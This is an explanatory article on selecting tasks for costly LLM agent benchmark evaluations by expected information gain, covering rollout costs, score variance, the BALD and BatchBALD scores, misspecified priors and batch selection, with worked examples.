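# Choosing which tasks to run on expensive LLM agent systems by expected information gain

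## What an agent evaluation measures and why each run is expensive

An agent evaluation measures how well an AI system carries out tasks that take many steps, such as fixing a bug in a program or changing a flight booking under an airline's rules. The evaluator runs the system on a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, checks each result and reports a score. One attempt at one task can cost several dollars and take hours, and benchmarks hold dozens or hundreds of tasks, so evaluators look for ways to learn what they need from fewer attempts. One approach, from the statistical theory of experiments, is to predict how much each task's result would reduce uncertainty about a chosen question (the task's expected information gain) and then run the tasks with the highest values.

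Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on what the score will be used for, what an attempt costs, how much chance affects a single result, and how well the evaluator would do by picking tasks at random.

### One repair task, from prompt to test result

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks taken from real issues reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site. One task asks for a small addition to Django, a framework for building websites. Django's Paginator class splits a long list into pages, and the addition would let a program loop over those pages directly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran this task with the language model Qwen3-32B.

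A language model only produces text. To let it work on the code, Bjarnason and colleagues used nano-agent, a small program that sends the model the issue, runs any commands in its reply and returns their output. This kind of software, called a scaffold, manages the model's tools and memory and controls when to retry and the order of steps. The model and its scaffold together make up an agent system. A system in which several model instances exchange messages before giving a result is a multi-agent system.

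On the Paginator task, the model reasons about the request and then issues a command that searches the code for the class. The scaffold runs the search and adds the output to the conversation, and the model issues its next command. This repeats until the model has edited the code and stops. The sequence from prompt to finished edit is one rollout.

Automated tests then run on the edited code. These tests are the reference answer, a term that covers both stored correct answers and automatic tests of whether a result is correct. The outcome is the rollout's score, here 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Public leaderboards hold many outcomes of other agent systems on the same tasks, and several selection methods use these earlier results.

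Two rollouts of the Paginator task used the same model, scaffold and settings, but one failed and the other passed. Their first 93 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) were identical. At the 94th they diverged, and the model planned to search for the class in one rollout and to check the Django source in the other. The first plan led to a search of a single file, and the model later put the new method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second plan led to a search of a whole directory, a closer reading of the code and a repair that passed.

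### What the evaluator may want to know

Most evaluations report a success rate. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) defines it as an average over tasks and over the randomness of the system. If the system solves task i with probability pᵢ, the success rate is the mean of the pᵢ over all N tasks. For the Paginator task, pᵢ is between 0 and 1, but one rollout yields only a 0 or a 1.

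Readers of a leaderboard often need only the order of the systems. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) treats scores and rankings as separate targets, because a set of tasks that lowers every system's score by ten points still ranks the systems correctly. A company that wants to buy the best of five systems doesn't need to know the order of the other four, so it can stop paying to test a system once that system is clearly behind.

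Looking for failures calls for different runs than estimating a success rate does. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) collected 824 rollouts of 70 airline-support scenarios and found 24 scenarios in which the agent never failed. Running those 24 wastes money if the goal is to find failures, but an estimate of the success rate cannot simply leave them out, because they are about a third of the benchmark and omitting them would lower the estimate. The paper also weights failures by consequence, counting a failure in a scenario with an irreversible action five times as much as one in a read-only lookup, whereas a success rate counts both equally.

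### What the rollouts cost

The best public accounts of cost come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agent systems through shared software and records their costs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, a little under two dollars each. By April 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 26,597 rollouts, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

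An average of two dollars doesn't help much in planning a budget because costs vary so widely. Ndzomga broke down the leaderboard's costs by benchmark, using 242 full passes that cost about $46,000 in total. In a full pass, one agent system attempts every task once.

| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | Median cost of a full pass | Highest cost of a full pass | Range per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (reduced set) | software repair | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $0.08–32.00 |
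| CORE-Bench Hard | reproducing research papers | 45 | $66 | $510 | $0.05–11.33 |
| GAIA | questions that need web search | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.05–17.14 |
| Online Mind2Web | using live websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.02–5.37 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 65 | $67 | $625 | $0.00–9.62 |
| TAU-bench Airline | customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.01–3.61 |
| USACO | competitive programming | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.00–0.90 |

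The seven medians add up to about $790. On SWE-bench Verified, the cheapest system used DeepSeek R1 and cost eight cents per task, while the most expensive used Claude Opus 4.1 at a high reasoning setting and cost $32. Token prices account for part of this 400-fold difference. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests, a million input tokens cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and ten cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The choice of scaffold also matters. On Online Mind2Web, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, with accuracy only two percentage points apart. Both the model and the scaffold differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of either. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on that benchmark because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

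Those are 2025 models at 2025 prices, and token prices can fall quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. But tasks are also getting longer. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the fewest tokens any agent used to solve each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the time a skilled person would need. On the overall trend, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions, though individual tasks vary widely around it. AISI also estimates that the length of cybersecurity task the best models can complete, measured in a skilled person's time, has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, likewise reports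 fast progress by public models on work relevant to AI research, and adds that their abilities are getting harder to measure. A benchmark that is still hard enough to separate the best systems will therefore tend to contain long, expensive tasks.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 10 million tokens per rollout on 86 command-line tasks from TerminalBench and ran each task five times. Evaluating one model under one set of conditions would have used 4.3 billion tokens if every rollout had reached that limit, compared with about 2.5 billion in the logs of Kapoor and colleagues' entire study.

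A lower cap on tokens would save money but also change what the evaluation measures, because the longest tasks hit the cap first. One of AISI's cybersecurity exercises takes a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who wants to know what a system can do with a large token budget is better off running fewer tasks in full than cutting every task short.

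Time and capacity also limit agent evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues note that a benchmark can take weeks if its tasks run one after another. They cut this to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once, but an evaluator who waits for each outcome before choosing the next task loses much of that speed. METR says on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that limited capacity may delay a model's measurement or lead METR to skip a release. Grading can also be expensive. Hugging Face puts the cost of one evaluation on PaperBench, where agents must replicate 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500, including $1,320 for grading.

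### How much one score moves from run to run

Variation like that between the two Paginator rollouts is not unusual. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two sampling settings. They ran each combination ten times on the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation of the score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

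Half of the combinations used temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token and should in theory produce the same output every time. In practice, rounding errors and the way the hardware groups requests still change an occasional token, and the rest of the rollout builds on that change. With Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold, scores at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

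Much of the variation comes from tasks that a system solves only sometimes. In R2E-Gym, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times, so five attempts would give mixed results on roughly 37% of tasks. For Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, that share was about 27% in nano-agent. None of the three is close to the current frontier, and the best systems of late 2026 may well be steadier on these tasks, but there is less reason to expect them to be steadier on tasks at the edge of their ability.

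Small differences between systems are therefore very expensive to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation, an evaluator needs nine full passes per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level, and 36 passes per system for a one-point improvement. Comparing two systems two points apart would take eighteen passes over 500 tasks and cost about $29,000 at Ndzomga's median of $3.26 a task.

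### The baseline: a random sample of tasks

The simplest way to save money is to draw k of the N tasks at random and report the share that the system solves. The estimate is right on average, and choosing the tasks costs nothing because it requires no earlier results or statistical model. To be worth using, any other selection method has to give a more accurate estimate for the same total spending.

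Suppose for the moment that each task has one fixed outcome and that a share p of all N outcomes are successes. The standard error of the sample's score, meaning its typical distance from p, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/k) × √((N − k)/(N − 1)).

The left-hand factor is the standard error of a poll. The right-hand factor corrects for the finite pool of tasks and falls to zero when the sample contains every task. With p = 0.6 and N = 500, the standard error is 6.6 percentage points at k = 50 and 4.4 points at k = 100. So a system with a true score of 60% will score below 47% or above 73% on about one in twenty samples of 50 tasks.

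Measured errors agree quite well with the formula. Johnson and Helm drew random samples of SWE-bench Verified tasks for 107 agent systems and compared each sample's score with the official one. The average absolute error was 17.5 points with five tasks and 8.2 points with twenty. If errors follow a bell curve, their average absolute size is about 0.8 standard errors, so the formula gives 17 and 8.6 points for p = 0.6.

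Outcomes are not really fixed, of course. When k = N the formula gives an error of zero, yet a full pass still has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. To include this, split p(1 − p) into two parts. Let B be the variance of the success probabilities pᵢ across tasks, and let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the part due to chance within a task. The two always add up to p(1 − p). If chance acts independently on each task, the error of one rollout on each of k random tasks, measured against the true success rate, is

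SE = √((B × (N − k)/(N − 1) + W)/k).

A standard deviation of 1.5 points for a full pass over 500 tasks implies W = 0.1125, which leaves B = 0.1275 when p = 0.6. The error is then 6.7 points at 50 tasks and 4.6 at 100, barely more than before. At these sample sizes, a large part of the error comes from which tasks the evaluator happens to draw. A better choice of tasks could in principle reduce that part, but it would not remove W.

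Repeating tasks reduces W but uses rollouts that could go to new tasks. With 100 rollouts, attempting 100 tasks once each gives an error of 4.6 points, compared with 5.9 points for attempting 50 tasks twice each. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury note that more tasks with fewer attempts each can be the best use of a budget for estimating mean accuracy, but their own search for serious failures does better by returning to the scenarios that look dangerous.

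### Prior, posterior and entropy

To choose tasks better than at random, an evaluator needs to measure how uncertain she is and how much an outcome would change that uncertainty. Suppose she knows that a new agent system is either strong, solving 80% of tasks of a certain kind, or weak, solving 40%. Before running any tasks, she gives each possibility a probability of 50%. These probabilities are her prior.

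She runs one task and the system succeeds. Out of 100 imagined cases, 50 would involve a strong system, with 40 successes, and 50 a weak one, with 20 successes. Of the 60 successes, 40 come from strong systems, so her updated probability that this system is strong, called the posterior, is 40/60, or 67%. Had the system failed, the posterior would have been 10/40, or 25%, because 10 of the 40 failures come from strong systems.

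Entropy puts a number on the uncertainty that remains. For hypotheses with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, it is

H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + …),

measured in bits. It is zero when one hypothesis is certain, and with two hypotheses it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they are equally likely. The evaluator starts at 1 bit. After a success she is at 0.92 bits, and after a failure she would be at 0.81.

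Suppose she had instead picked an easy task, which a strong system solves 99% of the time and a weak one 95%. A success would raise her probability that the system is strong only from 50% to 51%, leaving the entropy at almost exactly 1 bit. A failure would cut that probability to 17%, but she can expect a failure only 3% of the time. The rollout might cost the same few dollars either way.

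## Expected information gain and the BALD score

Before running either of the two tasks, the evaluator can calculate how much uncertainty she should expect each to remove. She starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. On the task with success chances of 80% and 40%, she would have 0.92 bits left after a success and 0.81 after a failure. Weighted by the predicted chances of success (60%) and failure (40%), these average 0.88 bits, an expected drop of about 0.12. The same calculation for the easy task gives an expected drop of 0.011 bits, less than a tenth as much.

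This average drop is the expected information gain (EIG). Write x for the task, y for its outcome and θ for the unknown, here whether the system is weak or strong. Then

EIG(x) = H[θ] − Σ_y p(y | x) H[θ | y, x].

H[θ] is the entropy of the prior, p(y | x) is the predicted probability of outcome y, and H[θ | y, x] is the entropy that would remain after seeing y.

### Lindley, MacKay and Houlsby

Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) derived expected information gain from Claude Shannon's work on information and applied it to experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Loredo's *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* (2004) describes the proposal as a choice of utility, in which the value of a result is the negative entropy of the posterior and the best experiment has the highest average value over its possible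 results. This gives the same ranking as expected information gain because the prior entropy is the same for every candidate experiment.

MacKay (1992) applied the idea to machine learning in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. The paper derives three criteria that a learning program can use to choose informative measurements, which differ in what the measurements should be informative about. All three assume that the set of hypotheses is correct, which MacKay warned "may prove to be their main weakness".

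*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) rearranged the expected information gain into a form that is much easier to compute, and named it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. Most people now use this form. The paper's setting was active learning, where a program chooses which data points to pay people to label. A label is the correct class of a data point, such as the object in a photograph.

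### Deriving the BALD form

Computing the gain from its definition requires a posterior for every combination of task and possible outcome. With 500 tasks that can each pass or fail, the evaluator must compute 1,000 posteriors before picking a single rollout. This is easy with only two hypotheses, but if the unknown is a long list of numbers and each posterior takes ten seconds to fit, one choice takes almost three hours. The entropy of a posterior over many numbers is also hard to estimate. Houlsby and colleagues worked with a model in which the unknown is a function with infinitely many parameters, and the original formula isn't well defined in that case.

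The way around this is Bayes' rule. Entropy is an average of −log₂ of a probability, so the expected drop in entropy is the average logarithm of the ratio between posterior and prior:

EIG(x) = Σ_θ Σ_y p(θ) p(y | θ, x) log₂ [p(θ | y, x) / p(θ)].

Bayes' rule says that p(θ | y, x) / p(θ) = p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x). Putting the right-hand ratio into the formula and splitting the logarithm gives

EIG(x) = H[y | x] − Σ_θ p(θ) H[y | θ, x].

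This is the BALD score when θ stands for a model's parameters. The left-hand term is the entropy of the prediction after averaging it over all the hypotheses. We subtract from it the average entropy that would remain if we knew which hypothesis was true.

This version uses only the evaluator's current probabilities for the hypotheses and each hypothesis's predicted chance of success. She doesn't need posteriors for imagined outcomes, so she fits one posterior after each rollout instead of 1,000. The entropies are now over a pass or a fail, which takes one line of arithmetic.

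The derivation also shows that the gain is symmetric. On average, observing the outcome reduces uncertainty about the system by as much as knowing the system would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. This quantity is the mutual information between the system and the outcome.

### Three tasks and what they are worth

Suppose again that a new agent system is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that the evaluator has the budget for one rollout on one of three tasks. Task A is a difficult repair that strong systems usually manage and weak ones usually don't. Task B depends on an unreliable website that responds half the time, and any system succeeds when the site responds. Task C is a simple edit.

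| Task | Success chance if weak | Success chance if strong | Predicted chance | Entropy of the prediction | Average entropy under each hypothesis | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 bits |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 bits |
| C | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.945 | 0.307 | 0.275 | 0.032 bits |

For task A, the predicted chance is the average of 0.1 and 0.9, which is 0.5, and a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. If she knew the system was strong, she would expect success with probability 0.9, and the entropy of that prediction is

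−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.469.

For a weak system, the probabilities of success and failure are swapped, so the entropy is the same. The gain is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The original definition gives the same gain, because a success would raise the probability of "strong" to 90%, a failure would lower it to 10%, and either result would leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty.

Task C scores low for the same reason as the earlier easy task. A failure would remove more than half a bit of uncertainty, but she gives it only a 5.5% probability.

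On both task A and task B, the evaluator can do no better than guess whether a rollout will pass. On task A, she is unsure because she doesn't know whether the system is weak or strong, and a rollout helps to settle that. On task B, she would be just as unsure if she knew everything about the system, and no number of rollouts would help her tell weak from strong. The entropy of a prediction is the sum of these two kinds of uncertainty. The reducible part (often called epistemic) is the expected information gain, which is 0.531 bits for A and zero for B. The irreducible part (aleatoric) is the average entropy under each hypothesis, which is 0.469 bits for A and 1 bit for B.

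A rule that picks the least predictable task does not distinguish A from B. Houlsby and colleagues tested such a rule, maximum entropy sampling, on artificial data with a block of randomly labelled points along the boundary between two classes. It did badly because it ignores how much of the uncertainty is noise. On data without noise, maximum entropy sampling and BALD are equivalent. They also performed about equally well on many of the real datasets, and Houlsby and colleagues took this as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Agent benchmarks contain a lot of noise, as the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues showed, so an evaluator who picks the least predictable tasks may well spend much of her budget on tasks like B.

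Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on the hypotheses. If the evaluator could check the website before each rollout, they could predict the outcome of task B, but that outcome would still not separate weak systems from strong ones.

The scores also change as outcomes arrive. After one rollout of task A, whatever its result, the expected gain from running it again falls from 0.531 to 0.211 bits. The usual procedure is to run the task with the highest score, update the probabilities and rescore every task. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, notes that this is slightly short-sighted because it ignores how the present choice affects what later ones can add. Finding the best whole sequence is generally intractable, but Houlsby and colleagues cite results showing that the step-by-step rule can come close to it. Picking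 several tasks before seeing any outcome needs a different score, since two tasks with high individual scores may supply the same information.

### From classifiers to agent systems

Most work on BALD is about training classifiers, and its vocabulary can mislead an evaluator.

| Symbol | Training an image classifier | Evaluating an agent system |
|---|---|---|
| x | a photograph without a label | a task on the benchmark |
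| y | the correct class of the photograph | the outcome of one rollout |
| θ | the parameters of the classifier | a property of the agent system, such as its ability |

In the evaluation column, θ stands for the unknown properties of the system that the evaluator's surrogate model represents, not the language model's billions of weights. The surrogate is a separate, cheap statistical model that predicts the outcome of an expensive rollout. In the example, it is the table of success chances. If the evaluator cares about something other than θ, such as the success rate on the whole benchmark, a high BALD score is not necessarily what she wants.

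Computing the score also requires predictions before any rollout. The 0.1 and the 0.9 for task A might come from earlier results, the text of the task or an expert's estimate of its difficulty. If the evaluator has no reason to predict differently for different tasks, every task gets the same score, and she might as well draw them at random.

According to Rainforth and colleagues, an expected information gain strictly requires only a process that generates pairs of an unknown and an outcome. An evaluator could get these pairs from a leaderboard by treating each earlier system as a hypothesis about the new one and looking up its recorded outcome, but most leaderboards hold one outcome per system and task, and a single 0 or 1 is not a success chance. If the evaluator treats it as one, each hypothesis predicts its outcome with certainty, and the irreducible part of the uncertainty disappears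 from the calculation. Task B, which half of the earlier systems happened to pass, then scores a full bit, the same as a task that perfectly separates strong systems from weak ones. A surrogate that estimates chances strictly between 0 and 1 avoids this mistake.

### Getting disagreement from samples

With more than a handful of hypotheses, the evaluator can draw a sample of them instead of listing them all. Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, used BALD to choose which pairs of options to show a human expert for comparison, and their formula for a yes-or-no answer carries over directly to a pass-or-fail outcome. Draw T settings of θ from the posterior and let p₁ to p_T be the success chances they predict for a task. Then

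gain ≈ h((p₁ + … + p_T)/T) − (h(p₁) + … + h(p_T))/T,

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of an outcome with success chance p. Three samples that predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give a gain of 0.19 bits, whereas three that all predict 0.5 give zero. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, describe the combination that produces a high score: the averaged prediction is uncertain while the individual samples are fairly sure of themselves, which can only happen if they disagree.

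An ensemble can replace posterior samples. The evaluator fits the surrogate several times, each time on a different random selection of the earlier results, and treats each fitted copy as one hypothesis. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) include ensembles among the models to which the score applies, and note that people often use BALD even when the method that updates the predictions isn't Bayesian. But the copies must report probabilities rather than votes. Two copies that predict 0.49 and 0.51 would vote in opposite directions, which looks like the greatest possible disagreement, but the gain is only 0.0003 bits. Houlsby and colleagues found that a committee choosing points by vote did poorly on the noisy artificial data for this reason.

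With few sampled hypotheses, the formula underestimates the gain on average. If the evaluator in the example draws only two, half the time she draws the same one twice and the formula gives zero for task A, so her average estimate is 0.27 bits instead of 0.53. More draws take almost no compute when the surrogate is a simple statistical model, but a lot when it is a large neural network. Kirsch and colleagues used ten draws in one of their image experiments.

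Expected information gain is easier to compute when outcomes are a pass or a fail, as most are in agent evaluation, because the evaluator can go through the possible outcomes one by one. This is not possible when a score can take any value on a continuous scale. The standard method then needs a second simulation inside the first, and Rainforth and colleagues report that for most problems its mean squared error falls no faster than the amount of computation to the power −2/3. Halving the typical error therefore takes at least eight times the computation, compared with four times for an ordinary simulation.

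### When the prior is wrong

All of these calculations take the evaluator's probabilities as given. Suppose she is 95% sure that a system is strong when it is actually weak. She then expects only 0.115 bits from task A and may decide that the rollout isn't worth paying for. If she does run it, the system will probably fail, which lowers her probability for "strong" to 68% and raises her entropy from 0.29 to 0.91 bits. A surprising outcome can leave her less certain than before, even though the expected gain, an average over outcomes, is never negative. A second failure lowers the probability to 19%.

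So an overconfident prior wastes some rollouts, but the outcomes correct it as long as the truth started with some probability. If she had started out 100% certain, every task would have scored zero and no outcome could have changed her mind.

### When every hypothesis is wrong

Misspecification, where none of the hypotheses is true, is a more serious problem. Suppose the system is neither weak nor strong and solves task A exactly half the time. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of "strong" by nine, and each failure divides them by nine. After nine rollouts the numbers of successes and failures cannot be equal, so the evaluator is at least 90% sure of one of the two false hypotheses. About half the time, the counts differ by three or more and she is over 99.8% sure. Which hypothesis she favours depends on chance. The expected gain of further rollouts has meanwhile shrunk almost to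 nothing, just as it would if she had identified the system correctly.

Rainforth and colleagues explain that Bayesian methods represent uncertainty within a model but not uncertainty about whether the model is right. They describe cases in which adaptive selection kept choosing similar experiments. When the model is a straight line, for instance, the expected gain about its slope and height is always greatest at the ends of the range, whatever the prior. If the true relationship is a curve, this selection method never detects it because it takes no measurements in the middle. Random sampling has a clear advantage here because it keeps selecting tasks of every kind.

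Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, emphasise that the surrogate affects the result twice, because it selects the data and then interprets them. They split the squared error of a model's predictions into three terms: the error that even the best version of the model would make, the distance between that version and the one fitted to the data, and a term that depends on whether those two errors point the same way. Well-chosen data can make the two errors partly cancel, but expected information gain does not favour such data. Tang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the total error, which grows with the mismatch between the selected inputs and the ones that matter in the end. If a type of task makes up 20% of a benchmark but only 2% of the chosen rollouts, the mismatch is a factor of ten. They propose adding terms to the score that favour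 representative data and errors that cancel, and in their experiments this did better than choosing by informativeness alone.

### When the predicted chances are too extreme

Overconfident predictions are perhaps the most likely fault in agent evaluation, because there are often few earlier results. Suppose the evaluator has results from six systems, and on some task the three strong ones all passed and the three weak ones all failed. Taken at face value, these results give success chances of 1 and 0 and a gain of one bit, the highest possible score. But a task like B produces exactly this pattern by luck one time in 64. Among 500 such tasks, about eight would show it, and a rule that picks the highest scores would run those eight first. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of the score, which can favour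 experiments that look highly informative under the assumed model but yield less information than expected.

Treating the success chances as uncertain helps. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of BALD for quantities that affect the outcome but are of no interest in themselves, which averages over them within each hypothesis before taking any entropies. If every success chance is equally likely beforehand, three passes out of three give an average chance of 0.8, and no passes out of three give 0.2. The task's score then drops from 1 bit to 0.28 bits. An informative task with the same six outcomes would also score 0.28 bits, so only more results from earlier runs can distinguish it from a task whose results differed by chance.

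Abdulsamad and colleagues guard against model error in general. They consider changes to the assumed probabilities within a fixed limit, and look for the experiments that perform best under the worst such change. In their method, the evaluator raises each predicted probability to a power α between 0 and 1 before updating, so that every outcome counts for less. With α = 0.5, a success on task A multiplies the odds of "strong" by three instead of nine, which raises its probability to 75% instead of 90%. Their robust version of the gain falls to 0.32 bits for A and 0.018 bits for C and stays at zero for B, so the order of the tasks doesn't change. The method keeps the evaluator from becoming too confident too quickly, but in this example it doesn't help her identify a task whose predictions are especially bad, and she has to choose α before seeing any data.

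Another approach replaces the predicted probabilities in the update with a loss function that is less sensitive to model error. In the experiments in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025), this approach performed about as well as the standard method when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong. None of these corrections can add information that the surrogate lacks. Rainforth and colleagues concede that simple heuristics can be the better choice when nobody can build an accurate model.

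An evaluator can test her surrogate cheaply by running some tasks at random and comparing the outcomes with its predictions. Suppose it predicts a 90% chance of success on each of twenty such tasks. If the true chance is 60%, she will see about 12 successes instead of the predicted 18, which makes the error obvious. An error is harder to detect if the true chance is 80%, because she will see about 16 successes, and she would see 16 or fewer 13% of the time even if the surrogate were accurate.

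## Choosing several tasks at once

An evaluator who picks tasks one at a time loses most of the speedup from running them in parallel. *CORE-Bench* (2024) estimates that its 270 tasks could take more than 20 days to run one after another, but they took a little over two hours in parallel. The speedup depends on the setup and was smaller in *UI-Evol* (2025), where 30 machines cut a full pass over OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop-computer tasks, from about ten hours to 2.5.

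To use parallel machines, the evaluator has to choose a batch of tasks before she sees any of their outcomes.

### Why high-scoring tasks repeat one another

Filling a batch with the tasks that have the highest BALD scores can overestimate how much the evaluator will learn, because each score is calculated for a task run alone. Suppose she still has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a system is weak or strong, and she starts two independent runs of task A together. Each run by itself is expected to provide 0.531 bits, but the pair can't provide the sum of 1.062 bits because that exceeds her total uncertainty.

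To get the correct figure, she has to treat the two outcomes as one result. A strong system passes both runs with probability 0.81 and a weak one with probability 0.01, so her predicted chance of two passes is 0.41. Two failures have the same chance, and each of the two mixed results has a chance of 0.09. The entropy of this prediction is 1.680 bits. If she knew whether the system was strong or weak, 2 × 0.469 = 0.938 bits would remain, so the joint gain is 0.742 bits. The second run adds only the 0.211 bits calculated earlier, and a third would add 0.120.

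Two different repair tasks with the same chances of success would overlap just as much. Benchmarks seem to contain a lot of this overlap. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) observes that many items in safety tests probe similar behaviour. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, cites studies in which fewer than 20% of the items in some widely used question sets gave results close to those of the full set.

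Overlap between tasks matters when a different task would have added more information. Suppose the evaluator also wants to know whether the system is good at using websites. She gives this a probability of 50% and considers it unrelated to skill at repair, so she now has 2 bits of uncertainty in total. Task D is a website task that a system good at using websites solves 80% of the time and any other system solves 20% of the time.

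| Candidate | Gain by itself | Gain added to a batch that already holds task A |
|---|---|---|
| Another repair with the same chances as A | 0.531 bits | 0.211 bits |
| Website task D | 0.278 bits | 0.278 bits |
| Simple edit C | 0.032 bits | 0.013 bits |

By individual scores she would run the two repairs and expect 0.742 bits. One repair and the website task would give her 0.809.

### The BatchBALD score

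Kirsch and colleagues corrected the double counting by scoring the whole batch at once:

BatchBALD(x₁, …, x_b) = H[y₁, …, y_b | x₁, …, x_b] − Σ_θ p(θ) H[y₁, …, y_b | θ, x₁, …, x_b].

This is the BALD formula with a list of b outcomes instead of one. If the outcomes are independent once θ is known, the right-hand term is the sum of the individual entropies. Overlap between tasks then affects only the left-hand term, the entropy of the whole pattern of passes and failures.

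There are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ ways to pick 10 tasks from 500, too many to score. Kirsch and colleagues instead use a greedy algorithm, which starts with an empty batch and repeatedly adds the task that gives the highest joint score with those already chosen, until the batch is full. Picking 10 tasks from 500 this way requires computing 4,955 joint scores. In the example, the algorithm picks a repair, then the website task, then the other repair.

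The greedy choice works well because the BatchBALD score is submodular, which means it has diminishing returns. Adding an element to a small set helps more than adding it to a larger set that contains the small one (Golovin and Krause, 2011). Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) proved that greedy selection comes close to the best set under this condition.

Suppose a partly built greedy batch gains less information than the best batch of b tasks. Adding all b tasks from the best batch would close the gap. With diminishing returns, their separate contributions add up to at least as much as their joint contribution, so at least one of them would close 1/b or more of the gap by itself. The greedy algorithm adds the task with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/b of the remaining gap. After b steps, at most (1 − 1/b)ᵇ of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/e, or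 about 37%. The greedy batch therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best batch's gain. For a batch of two, the guarantee is 75%.

The guarantee is relative to the best batch according to the evaluator's surrogate model. If the surrogate is wrong about the tasks, that batch may be a poor one, and the guarantee does not limit the error in the success rate she reports.

The proof also needs the outcomes to be independent given θ, which may not hold for tasks that share a website. Any system passes task B if the task's unreliable website responds. Suppose another task uses the same site at the same moment, and a strong system solves it whenever the site responds, while a weak one never does. Alone, this second task provides 0.311 bits and B provides none. Together they provide 0.5 bits, because a pass on B shows that the site was working, so a failure on the other task must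 be due to the system. B adds 0.189 bits to the batch, more than it provides alone, so returns are increasing and the 63% guarantee no longer applies.

### Computing the joint score

The left-hand term of BatchBALD is a sum over every possible pattern of outcomes. Ten pass-or-fail tasks have 1,024 patterns, 20 have about a million, and 50 have about 10¹⁵. A batch of ten images, each with ten possible classes, has ten billion.

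Sampling estimates the entropy without listing every possible pattern of outcomes. The program draws a hypothesis from the current probabilities, simulates an outcome for each task under that hypothesis, and calculates the probability of the resulting pattern, averaged over all hypotheses. It repeats this many times, and the average of −log₂ of these probabilities is the estimate. Kirsch and colleagues used 10,000 patterns and computed the score exactly only for about the first four images in a batch. An evaluator with pass-or-fail outcomes can compute the score exactly for larger batches, since 13 tasks have only 8,192 patterns.

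### The image experiments

Kirsch and colleagues tested BatchBALD on image classifiers. In each experiment, they trained a classifier on a few labelled images, chose a batch of new images, obtained their labels (the correct classes) and retrained the classifier. The results are medians of six trials.

To make the overlap extreme, they took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and put three slightly different copies of every image in the pool. With batches of ten, choosing the highest BALD scores did worse than choosing images at random, while BatchBALD still performed well. As they raised the number of extra copies from none to four, the number of labels needed for 90% accuracy rose from 120 to 300 with BALD but stayed at about 100 with BatchBALD.

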